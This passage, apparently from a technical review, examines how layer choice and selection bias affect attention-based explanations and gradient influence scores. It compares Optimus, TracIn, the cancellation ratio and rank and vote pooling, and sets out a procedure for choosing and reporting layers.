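Instead of searching for a layer that works well in general, one can choose separately for each input. *An Attention Matrix for Every Decision* (Mylonas, Mollas and Tsoumakas, 2022) does this for text classifiers with Optimus, a method based on attention weights. Optimus averages the attention heads, multiplies them, or selects one. It does the same with the layers, then extracts token scores from the resulting matrix in one of four ways, such as taking the row of the classification position. For BERT, which has 12 layers with 12 heads each, this gives 14 × 14 × 4 = 784 candidate explanations for every text.

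Optimus keeps the candidate with the highest Ranked Faithful Truthfulness (RFT). To compute RFT, one replaces each token separately with an unknown-word marker and records the drop in the predicted probability, dᵢ. If all the attribution scores are positive, as attention weights are, then

RFT = (1/S) · Σᵢ dᵢ / rᵢ

where S is the number of tokens and rᵢ is the rank of token i. For a token with a negative score, dᵢ changes sign, because removing that token should raise the probability. A score of zero earns a penalty equal to the size of the change. Suppose three tokens cause drops of 0.30, 0.10 and 0.05. Ranking them in that order gives (0.30 + 0.05 + 0.017)/3 = 0.122, and swapping the first two gives (0.10 + 0.15 + 0.017)/3 = 0.089.

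The defence of this approach is that RFT needs no labels. A user can compute it for any new text, so Optimus can select in the same way in use as in the experiment. Its average RFT on a test set is then a fair estimate of the RFT that users will get, and in that narrow sense there is no selection bias.

Once RFT has been used to select a candidate, it can no longer serve as independent evidence of that candidate's faithfulness. RFT is only a proxy, and its errors vary between candidates, so a search through 784 of them will favour those whose scores the errors raise. For example, the marker may have happened to confuse the model at a token that a candidate ranks highly.

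Scoring each token by its own drop dᵢ gives the highest possible RFT, because every sign and every rank is then correct. This method is blank-out, and it takes the same model runs as computing RFT. A user who accepts RFT as the definition of faithfulness could therefore report the drops directly and beat Optimus on every text. Otherwise, they need other evidence that the chosen candidate is good.

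Mylonas and colleagues compared explanations with evidence that people had marked, using the area under the precision-recall curve, which is high when the marked parts of the text rank near the top. For BERT, they compared the usual default, the mean over heads and layers, with two versions of Optimus. The batch version chooses one candidate on an initial set of texts and keeps it for all later ones, while the other chooses again for each text.

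| Dataset | RFT, default | RFT, chosen once | RFT, chosen per text | Human evidence, default | Human evidence, chosen once | Human evidence, chosen per text |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Hate speech | 0.455 | 0.465 | 0.528 | 0.366 | 0.374 | 0.369 |
| Cancer abstracts | 0.239 | 0.240 | 0.349 | 0.554 | 0.557 | 0.511 |
| Film reviews | 0.132 | 0.137 | 0.242 | 0.176 | 0.183 | 0.188 |
| Writing style | 0.226 | 0.269 | 0.408 | 0.399 | 0.483 | 0.479 |
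| Sentence pairs | 0.246 | 0.453 | 0.636 | 0.411 | 0.510 | 0.500 |

Choosing a setup for each text raised RFT considerably on all five datasets, but on four of them the explanations agreed less with the human evidence than those from a single fixed setup. On the cancer abstracts, RFT rose from 0.239 to 0.349 while agreement fell from 0.554 to 0.511, below the default. Mylonas and colleagues acknowledge that the setup with the best RFT for a text may not have the best agreement.

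They had chosen RFT partly because it tracked this agreement, with an average correlation of 0.73 across explanation methods for BERT. But that correlation came from each method's average score, before anyone selected explanations by RFT, so it doesn't guarantee that the winner among 784 candidates for one text will also agree better with humans. Human agreement measures plausibility, so the lower figures don't prove that the explanations became less faithful. A deletion curve that removes several tokens together would be a better check, because RFT removes them one at a time.

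The fixed choice looks like the better default on this evidence. It gave most of the gain in human agreement, and explaining a film review took about 0.01 seconds, compared with 132 seconds with a new search for each text.

Mylonas and colleagues also counted how often each layer operation agreed best with human evidence on a text. For BERT, the mean over layers was best on 36% of texts and the product on 2%. A single layer was best on the remaining 62%, but which layer it was varied from text to text, and only the first of the 12 reached 10%. With 12 layers to try on each text, some must have come out best by luck.

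Choosing a layer by eye is the same kind of selection, with the viewer's impression as the metric. An engineer looks at 12 heat maps of a photograph and keeps the one that marks out the object best. If each map has a 10% chance of looking convincing for no good reason, and the maps are independent, there is a 72% chance that at least one of them will. The chosen map will look right, but its appearance can't count as evidence that the model relied on the object.

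Choosing a layer by eye can still be useful, because people need to read the maps, and a layer with clear maps may be the right one for a presentation. The engineer can choose it by looking at a few images, keep it fixed, and measure its deletion score on others. Any pictures in the report should then come from randomly drawn images. If she picks them another way, she should say so. Šula does this for a set of example maps drawn from the 100 images that improved most, shown alongside others where the correction did damage.

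### A procedure for selection and reporting

Researchers can avoid most of these problems by working in a fixed order when they recommend a layer or compare one layer with a combination.

1. List the candidates before looking at any scores, together with the attribution method, the output under study, the metric and the replacement for removed parts. A short list reduces the bias and the computation. For a sum over later layers, 12 starting points will usually do instead of 4,095 subsets.
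2. Split the examples into a selection set and an evaluation set. Related examples, such as several X-rays of one patient, should stay in the same set.
3. Run the sweep on the selection set and choose both the best single layer and the best combination. If several candidates are practically tied, take the simplest.
4. Freeze everything, including the way the maps are rescaled and enlarged.
5. Score the frozen options once on the evaluation set, and report the difference between them with a paired interval.

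If the researcher tries another layer because the result is disappointing, the evaluation set has become a second selection set. She then needs new examples for the final report.

For the paired interval, one subtracts the two options' scores on each example and works with the differences. If they have mean d̄ and standard deviation s over n examples, an approximate 95% interval is

d̄ ± 1.96 · s/√n

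Suppose the scores of both options have a standard deviation of 0.20 and correlate at 0.75, and the evaluation set has 400 examples. The per-example differences have a standard deviation of 0.20 × √(2 × 0.25) = 0.14, and the interval extends 0.014 on either side. Ignoring the pairing would double that to 0.028. With a measured advantage of 0.02, the paired interval would therefore exclude zero, but the unpaired interval would not.

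With few examples, a split leaves too little data to both choose a layer and score it, so cross-validation is the better option. One divides 100 examples into five groups of 20, chooses a layer using four groups, scores it on the fifth, and repeats this until each group has been used once for scoring. The average of the five scores estimates how well the whole procedure of sweeping the layers and choosing one works on new examples. In the earlier case of 12 equal layers, the expected value of this average is 0.60, not 0.633.

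This takes almost no extra computation when the candidates have no fitted parts. The researcher computes each example's score at each layer once, stores the scores in a table with 100 rows and 12 columns, and uses that table for all the selection and averaging. Learned layer weights and similar combinations need nested cross-validation. The researcher splits each set of 80 examples again, fitting the weights on some and comparing settings on the others, so the 20 examples kept for scoring affect neither step.

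The selected layer may differ across the five rounds, and this variation is worth reporting. The peak is stable if the selected layers are 5, 5, 6, 5 and 6. If they are 2, 9, 5, 11 and 3, the researcher can't tell from the data which layer is best and may as well use one that is quick to compute. To choose a layer for later use, she repeats the selection on all 100 examples, but she still reports the cross-validated average as the score.

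Evaluating on separate data doesn't correct for unequal tuning. If 20 settings were tried for a combination and only the default for the single layer, both scores on the evaluation set will be fair, but their difference will still include the benefit of tuning. The single layer should be tuned over the same choices of rescaling, gradient treatment and other settings, with a search of similar size on the same selection set.

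The report should also include the score and its uncertainty for every candidate layer. Hou and Castanon's per-layer scores let a reader see that only one of their two conclusions holds when the layer changes. Sarpong and Commey propose a ten-item checklist for reporting the assumptions behind an attribution. For a study that chooses a layer, the checklist should also cover which layers were candidates, which examples were used to choose between them, and whether the reported score comes from those same examples.

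## Choosing layers when an explanation points to training examples

An explanation can also point to the data a model learned from. If a classifier labels a harmless comment as toxic, an engineer may want to find the training comments that led to the error, which may have been mislabelled. An influence score estimates how much one training example changed the model's behaviour on a given test example. The engineer again has to choose one layer, several or all of them, but the score uses the weight gradients from those layers instead of their activations.

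### Gradient dot products

The direct way to measure influence is to remove a training example, retrain the model and compare. With 50,000 examples, that means 50,000 training runs. TracIn, a method that Pruthi and colleagues proposed in 2020, estimates the effect from gradients instead. Let ∇ℓ(x) be the gradient of the model's loss on training example x with respect to its weights. A training step on x with learning rate η moves the weights by −η∇ℓ(x), and to first order this lowers the loss on test example x′ by

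η · ∇ℓ(x) · ∇ℓ(x′)

TracIn adds up this quantity over several saved versions of the model, called checkpoints. Training examples with positive scores are called proponents, because training on them helped with x′, and those with negative scores are called opponents.

Suppose a model has two weights in its first layer and one in its second. For the training example, the gradients are (2, −1) in the first layer and 0.5 in the second. For the test example, they are (1, 1) and 4. The first layer contributes 2 × 1 − 1 × 1 = 1 and the second 0.5 × 4 = 2, so the dot product over all weights is 3. The layers' contributions always add up to this dot product, so adding them counts nothing twice, unlike adding complete attributions to input parts. A layer with large gradients can still dominate the sum.

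Researchers leave layers out mainly to save computing resources. Ran, Xie and colleagues (2026) calculate in *Sketching the Readout of Large Language Models for Scalable Data Attribution* that storing the gradients of a model with 7 billion parameters for just 10,000 training examples would take about 140 terabytes. Researchers can instead keep every layer but compress its gradients. The method in *Follow the Gradient* (2026) stores 64 numbers per layer for each document, compared with 1,024 for an earlier form of compression. More often, researchers have used only the last layer.

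### The cancellation effect

Yeh, Taly and colleagues (2022), in *First is Better Than Last for Language Data Influence*, argue that the last layer is a poor choice because of what they call the cancellation effect. Training examples can pull a weight in opposite directions, so that it barely moves even though each pull is strong. For a set of weights W, they define the cancellation ratio as

C(W) = Σ η‖∇ℓ(xᵢ)‖ / Σ‖ΔW‖

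The numerator adds up the size of every training example's gradient with respect to W, over all checkpoints. The denominator adds up how far W moved between checkpoints. If two examples pull a single weight by 3 and −2.9, the pulls add up to 5.9 in size but the weight moves only 0.1, so the ratio is 59. If they pull by 0.6 and 0.4, the ratio is 1.

A weight with a high ratio contributed little to what the model learned, but it gives almost every training example a large influence score, which makes the important examples harder to identify. Yeh and colleagues expect this problem to be worse in later layers, where different examples activate the same features.

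They tested this by case deletion. For each test example, they removed the strongest proponents from the training data, retrained the model, and recorded the change in the probability of the correct class. That probability should fall when proponents are removed and rise when opponents are removed. They first used a small convolutional network that sorts news items into four topics. The table gives the average change over different numbers of removed examples.

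| Weights used for TracIn | Cancellation ratio | Proponents removed (lower is better) | Opponents removed (higher is better) |
|---|---|---|---|
| First layer | 1,863 | −0.077 | 0.045 |
| Second layer | 2,019 | −0.075 | 0.022 |
| Third layer | 3,126 | 0.012 | 0.006 |
| Last layer | 2,966 | −0.016 | −0.032 |
| All layers | 2,368 | −0.065 | 0.046 |

The two early layers have lower ratios and better deletion scores than the two late ones. The first layer and all the layers together are close enough to call a tie, since the first layer leads by 0.012 on proponents and trails by 0.001 on opponents. Yeh and colleagues conclude instead that the first layer outperforms all the layers together.

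These scores leave out the network's bias parameters. The network has only 102 biases and more than 21,000 other parameters outside the embedding layer, but the cancellation ratio was 16,789 for the biases and 2,555 for the weights. When the biases were included in the all-layer score, the effect of removing proponents shrank from −0.065 to −0.036, and the effect of removing opponents shrank from 0.046 to 0.011. A few parameters with large, conflicting gradients can therefore make a score summed over the whole network less effective.

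### The case for the word-embedding layer

The first layer of a language model is the word embedding, a table with one vector for each token. It is large (23 million parameters in the standard version of BERT), but a sentence has non-zero gradients only for the words it contains. TracIn on this layer is therefore a sum over the words that the training and test examples share, which is quick to compute.

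Yeh and colleagues point out that this measure depends on context as well as shared vocabulary, because the gradient for a word passes back through all the later layers. In one of their examples, the word "not" contributed 0.34 to the score between two sentences that had the same label and used it as a plain negation, but −0.05 to the score between one of those sentences and one containing "not only". The markers that open and close every text also count as shared words, so their gradients can link sentences that have no ordinary words in common.

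The main experiments used versions of BERT and RoBERTa and removed up to 100 training examples per test example, or up to 5,000 on the much larger MNLI dataset. For MNLI, the embedding score used only the ten words with the largest gradients in each text.

| Dataset and model | Last layer, proponents | Last layer, opponents | Embedding, proponents | Embedding, opponents |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic comments, BERT | −0.013 | 0.023 | −0.100 | 0.149 |
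| News topics, BERT | −0.021 | 0.028 | −0.166 | 0.130 |
| MNLI, BERT | 0.006 | 0.026 | −0.198 | 0.169 |
| Toxic comments, RoBERTa | 0.001 | 0.003 | −0.030 | 0.033 |

The embedding layer performs best in every comparison by a wide margin. To test whether word overlap alone explains this, Yeh and colleagues replaced gradient similarity with an ordinary measure of shared vocabulary. On toxic comments, this measure scored −0.067 and 0.063, which beat the last layer but not the embedding layer, so shared words account for some of the gain.

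Like many comparisons of input attributions, this one has a weak baseline. On the transformers, Yeh and colleagues compared the embedding layer with last-layer methods but not with the attention layers in between. They also limit their claim about the last layer to models trained as a whole to produce a single classification, and note that it may not hold for models that generate text.

### Cleaning noisy data, layer by layer

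*First is Not Really Better Than Last* (2025) tested the layers in between. Vitel and Chhabra used RoBERTa-Large, Llama-3.2 1B, Qwen-2.5 1.5B and Mistral 7B on eight tasks from GLUE, a standard language-understanding benchmark. For each task they took up to 4,500 training examples, flipped 20% of the labels at random, and fine-tuned the model with LoRA, which trains small added matrices and leaves the original weights fixed. They scored every training example by its influence on 500 validation examples, removed the lowest-scored 30%, retrained the model, and measured accuracy on 500 test examples. They repeated everything with ten random seeds.

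They divided each model into the embedding layer, four equal groups of attention layers and the classification head. Besides TracIn, they used Cosine, which divides the dot product by the lengths of the two gradients, and DataInf, which approximately corrects for the curvature of the loss. The table shows which part of the model won the most pairwise comparisons with scores averaged in the usual way. DataInf was too computationally demanding to run on the embeddings.

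| Model | Attention layers | TracIn | Cosine | DataInf |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| RoBERTa-Large | 24 | Embeddings | Third quarter | Fourth quarter |
| Llama-3.2 1B | 16 | First and second quarters | First and second quarters | Second quarter |
| Qwen-2.5 1.5B | 28 | Second quarter | Second and third quarters | First three quarters |
| Mistral 7B | 32 | First quarter | First quarter | Second quarter |

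On the three larger models, early and middle attention layers usually did best. The classification head came last or tied for last in 11 of the 12 combinations, so Vitel and Chhabra agree with Yeh and colleagues that it is a poor choice under averaging. The embedding layer did best only with TracIn on RoBERTa-Large, the smallest model. On that model, DataInf worked best with the last quarter of the layers, so the best layers depend on the influence method even when the model is the same.

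Vitel and Chhabra report a gap of 10 to 15% between the best and worst layers on Mistral. The gap varies a lot by task. With TracIn, the first quarter of the layers scored 80.4% on QNLI, which asks whether a sentence answers a question, compared with 71.0% for the head. On MRPC, a paraphrase task, the scores were 72.0% and 70.3%.

On Llama, no method clearly beat removing 30% of the examples at random. Accuracy averaged over the eight tasks was 76.3% with random removal and 76.0% with the best influence-based option. Removing all the mislabelled examples, plus enough clean ones to reach 30%, gave 82.2%, so a better choice of examples could have raised accuracy considerably. Many of the mislabelled examples had received high influence scores. In a follow-up experiment, using individual matrices from two middle layers worked somewhat better than random removal, but Vitel and Chhabra had picked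 those matrices because they detected the flipped labels best.

### Cancellation as a guide to layers

The embedding layer had the lowest cancellation ratio on all three models for which Vitel and Chhabra report it. On Mistral its average was 3.5, compared with 15.6 to 20.5 elsewhere in the model. But across layers and influence methods, the rank correlation between the ratio and accuracy after cleaning was between −0.4 and 0.3, and often close to zero. One reason may be that a layer's ratio hides large differences between its weights. More than half of the embedding weights had little or no cancellation, while others had complete cancellation.

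Vitel and Chhabra also prove that weights with high cancellation can help. They consider one mislabelled and one clean training example that pull a weight in opposite directions with almost equal strength. The weight hardly moves, so its cancellation ratio is very high, but the opposite pulls distinguish the two examples. They prove that, for some validation example, including this weight widens the gap between the two training examples' influence scores.

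Suppose the mislabelled example has gradients of −1 on an ordinary weight and −2.9 on a high-cancellation weight, while the clean example has gradients of 2 and 3. If a validation example has a gradient of 1 on both weights, using only the ordinary weight gives the mislabelled example a score of −1 and the clean example a score of 2, a gap of 3. Using both weights gives scores of −3.9 and 5, a gap of 8.9.

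This counterexample disproves a general rule against such weights, but it doesn't show that they usually help. The theorem also doesn't account for the direction of the gap. If the validation example's gradient on the second weight were −2 instead of 1, the scores would be 4.8 and −4. The gap would again be wider than 3, but the mislabelled example would now look like the helpful one.

Yeh and colleagues look for the few training examples behind one prediction, whereas Vitel and Chhabra look for a large group of examples that harm the model overall. Vitel and Chhabra also used a single checkpoint and kept the embeddings frozen during training, although Yeh and colleagues consider summing over checkpoints crucial to TracIn. The low correlations are a good reason not to choose layers for data cleaning by their cancellation ratio, but they don't overturn the original deletion results.

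### Ranks and votes

With 500 validation examples, each training example has 500 scores per layer, and averaging them can cancel large scores of opposite sign. Vitel and Chhabra propose two other ways to pool the scores. Both ignore validation examples that the model gets wrong. For validation example v and layer l, let n(x, v, l) be the number of training examples with a lower influence score than x. Then

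Rank(x) = Σᵥ Σₗ n(x, v, l)

Vote(x) = −Σᵥ Σₗ max(k − n(x, v, l), 0)

Rank is the rank sum described earlier, extended to validation examples. Under Vote, each validation example at each layer gives k votes to the training example with the lowest score, k − 1 to the next, and so on down to zero. Rank removes the training examples with the lowest totals, while Vote removes those with the most votes.

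Here are made-up scores for five training examples, three validation examples and one layer, with k = 2.

| Training example | Influence scores | Sum | Rank | Votes against |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | −3, −2, 20 | 15 | 4 | 4 |
| B | −1, −1, −1 | −3 | 3 | 3 |
| C | 1, 2, −2 | 1 | 5 | 2 |
| D | 2, 1, 1 | 4 | 7 | 0 |
| E | 3, 3, 2 | 8 | 11 | 0 |

Example A is the most harmful for two of the validation examples, but it scores 20 on the third, so summing the scores makes it look like the best of the five. Rank would remove B first and A second. Vote would remove A first, because it counts only how often an example comes near the bottom.

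This difference probably matters for TracIn. Mislabelled examples tend to have large gradients, and Vitel and Chhabra often found them at both ends of TracIn's ranking. The next table shows Mistral's accuracy with TracIn, averaged over the eight tasks in their detailed results. Random removal gave 73.6%.

| Layers used | Mean | Rank | Vote |
|---|---|---|---|
| Embeddings | 74.2% | 74.1% | 77.6% |
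| First quarter | 75.2% | 74.0% | 78.6% |
| Second quarter | 73.3% | 74.4% | 78.2% |
| Third quarter | 70.8% | 71.2% | 77.7% |
| Fourth quarter | 70.2% | 70.6% | 77.7% |
| Classification head | 70.2% | 70.6% | 77.7% |
| All | 70.2% | 73.3% | 78.3% |

With the mean, the choice of layer changes accuracy by five percentage points, and most choices are worse than removing examples at random. Using all the layers gives the same average accuracy as using only the head, and the two are within about a point of each other on every task. The head's gradients apparently dominate the sum because of their size. Rank removes this difference in scale and raises accuracy when using all the layers by three points.

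With Vote, every choice beats random removal, and the best and worst choices differ by only one point. In Vitel and Chhabra's overall ranking of options for Mistral, TracIn on the classification head rises from 12th to joint first, and TracIn on all layers rises from 14th to joint first. The ranking of layers therefore depends on the pooling rule, and a layer that looks useless under averaging may still contain the information needed.

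Most of the improvement from Rank and Vote must come from something other than combining layers, although Vitel and Chhabra present them as better ways to do that. Vote raised the classification head's result by 7.5 points, and because the head is a single layer, that gain can only come from how Vote pools the validation examples. Like Vote, Rank uses ranks and ignores wrongly predicted validation examples, but it raised the head's result by only 0.4 points. The decisive step therefore seems to be counting only the lowest-scored training examples. With Vote, combining all the layers scored slightly below using the first quarter of the layers alone.

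Vote isn't a safe default for every influence method. On Mistral, it lowered Cosine's accuracy in the second quarter from 74.5% to 72.5%. Cosine tends to place mislabelled examples in the middle of its ranking on this model, where they get few votes. On the other models, Vote also hurt results on some tasks, particularly CoLA, which asks whether sentences are grammatical.

Anyone who reimplements Vote also has to choose k. In the main text, k is the number of examples to be removed, which would be up to 1,350, but an appendix gives k = 30 for the main experiments. The appendix also reports that, on Qwen, values from 10 to 50 detected the most flipped labels with TracIn and DataInf.

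### Choosing a layer without retraining

Retraining a model for every layer, method and seed takes a lot of compute, so Vitel and Chhabra propose a measure that takes less, called the noise detection rate. This is the share of all mislabelled examples that fall among the lowest-scored 30%. If 900 labels were flipped and 600 of them are in that group, the rate is 67%. Random scores would give about 30%.

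The rate predicts accuracy after retraining much better than the cancellation ratio does. On Mistral, its rank correlation with accuracy was 0.4 to 0.6 using the mean, and 0.8 to 0.9 using Vote for every method except Cosine. On Llama, it was 0.5 to 0.6 using either the mean or Vote, except for Cosine with Vote, where it was only 0.2.

Choosing a layer this way requires knowing which labels are wrong. Someone with a real dataset could flip a small share of the labels on purpose, run the layer sweep, and choose the layer that best finds the flipped labels. But that layer may be good only at finding random label errors, and real errors often follow a pattern, as when annotators consistently misread sarcasm.

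Vitel and Chhabra's own results suggest that the best layer depends on the task. In an appendix, they tested whether influence scores link test examples to training examples of the same category, such as the same kind of grammar or mathematics exercise, without using mislabelled data. Performance was usually best around layers 20 to 24 on both Qwen and Mistral. On Mistral, that range is mostly in the third quarter of the layers, which had done badly at finding flipped labels with averaging. Early layers did poorly in the new test, which supports the claim that the first layer isn't generally best but doesn't support a general preference for early attention layers.

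The accuracy figures are also subject to selection bias. Vitel and Chhabra score each option by the best test accuracy the retrained model reached, which favours options whose accuracy fluctuates more, and they identify the best layers from these same test results. This bias can hardly explain a gain of 7.5 points, but a one-point difference between two groups of layers under Vote could well disappear on new data.

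### Middle layers and output layers in later work

Gu, Pang and Shen (2026), in *Robust LLM Data Selection via Content-Invariant Gradient Attribution*, provide an independent test of middle layers on a different task, which is choosing the most useful 5% of a pool of instructions for fine-tuning. They noticed that small changes in the wording of the validation examples could lead all-layer gradient methods to select quite different training data. Their method therefore looks for a layer with strong gradients that remain stable when the wording changes:

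score of layer l = strength − α · instability

Strength is the average size of the layer's gradient, adjusted by the optimizer's settings, and instability is how much this gradient varies between rewordings of the same example. Both are standardised across layers. With α = 0.7, a layer with strength 1.5 and instability 1 scores 0.8, while a weaker but steadier layer with strength 1 and instability −0.2 scores higher, at 1.14.

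The selected layers were between 12 and 16 of 32 in LLaMA-2-7B, and between 18 and 23 of 36 in Qwen3-4B. Gradients from the one selected layer gave an average overlap of 56% on LLaMA and 47% on Qwen between the data selected with different wordings. TracIn and LESS, which use all layers, reached at most 49% on LLaMA and 40% on Qwen. Average performance after fine-tuning was also higher with the single layer than with either all-layer method.

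This evidence is useful because Gu and colleagues chose the layer without looking at performance after fine-tuning, except when they set α on one of the five benchmarks. They also tried averaging the scores of the top three or five layers. The better of the two improved average performance by only 0.19 percentage points on LLaMA and 0.22 on Qwen, so a single well-chosen layer gave nearly all of the benefit. The advantage over the all-layer methods is less certain on Qwen, where the full method, which adds a measure of semantic similarity, was not significantly better than TracIn or LESS.

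Ran and colleagues take the opposite approach and use only the output layer, in models with up to 32 billion parameters. In the largest one, the squared size of this layer's gradient was 27.8 times that of the average transformer layer. They acknowledge that large gradients don't guarantee useful influence scores, since the scores depend on how the gradients differ between examples. Their other argument is practical. At each position, the output layer's gradient is the product of two vectors, the prediction error r and the final hidden vector h, so the dot product for two positions splits into

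(r · r′) × (h · h′)

Both vectors are available after a forward pass, so computing the score requires no backpropagation. On a 1-billion-parameter model, the compressed data took up 28 to 112 times less space than with RapidIn, an earlier gradient-based method. The method found training examples that contained a planted backdoor, and data selected with it improved further training.

The first factor may also explain why an output layer can work here when the classification head did so badly under averaging. In a two-class classifier, the prediction error amounts to one signed number, so the errors for all examples with the same label point the same way. In a model that predicts the next token, the error has an entry for every token in the vocabulary, so it can distinguish examples much more finely. But it can also distinguish them by the wrong features. For the query "The cat is sleeping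 on the blanket", the uncorrected score ranked "Cat food, blanket orders" above "Feline dozing on coverlet". Ran and colleagues correct for this by also comparing the errors in the space of token embeddings, which reversed that ranking.
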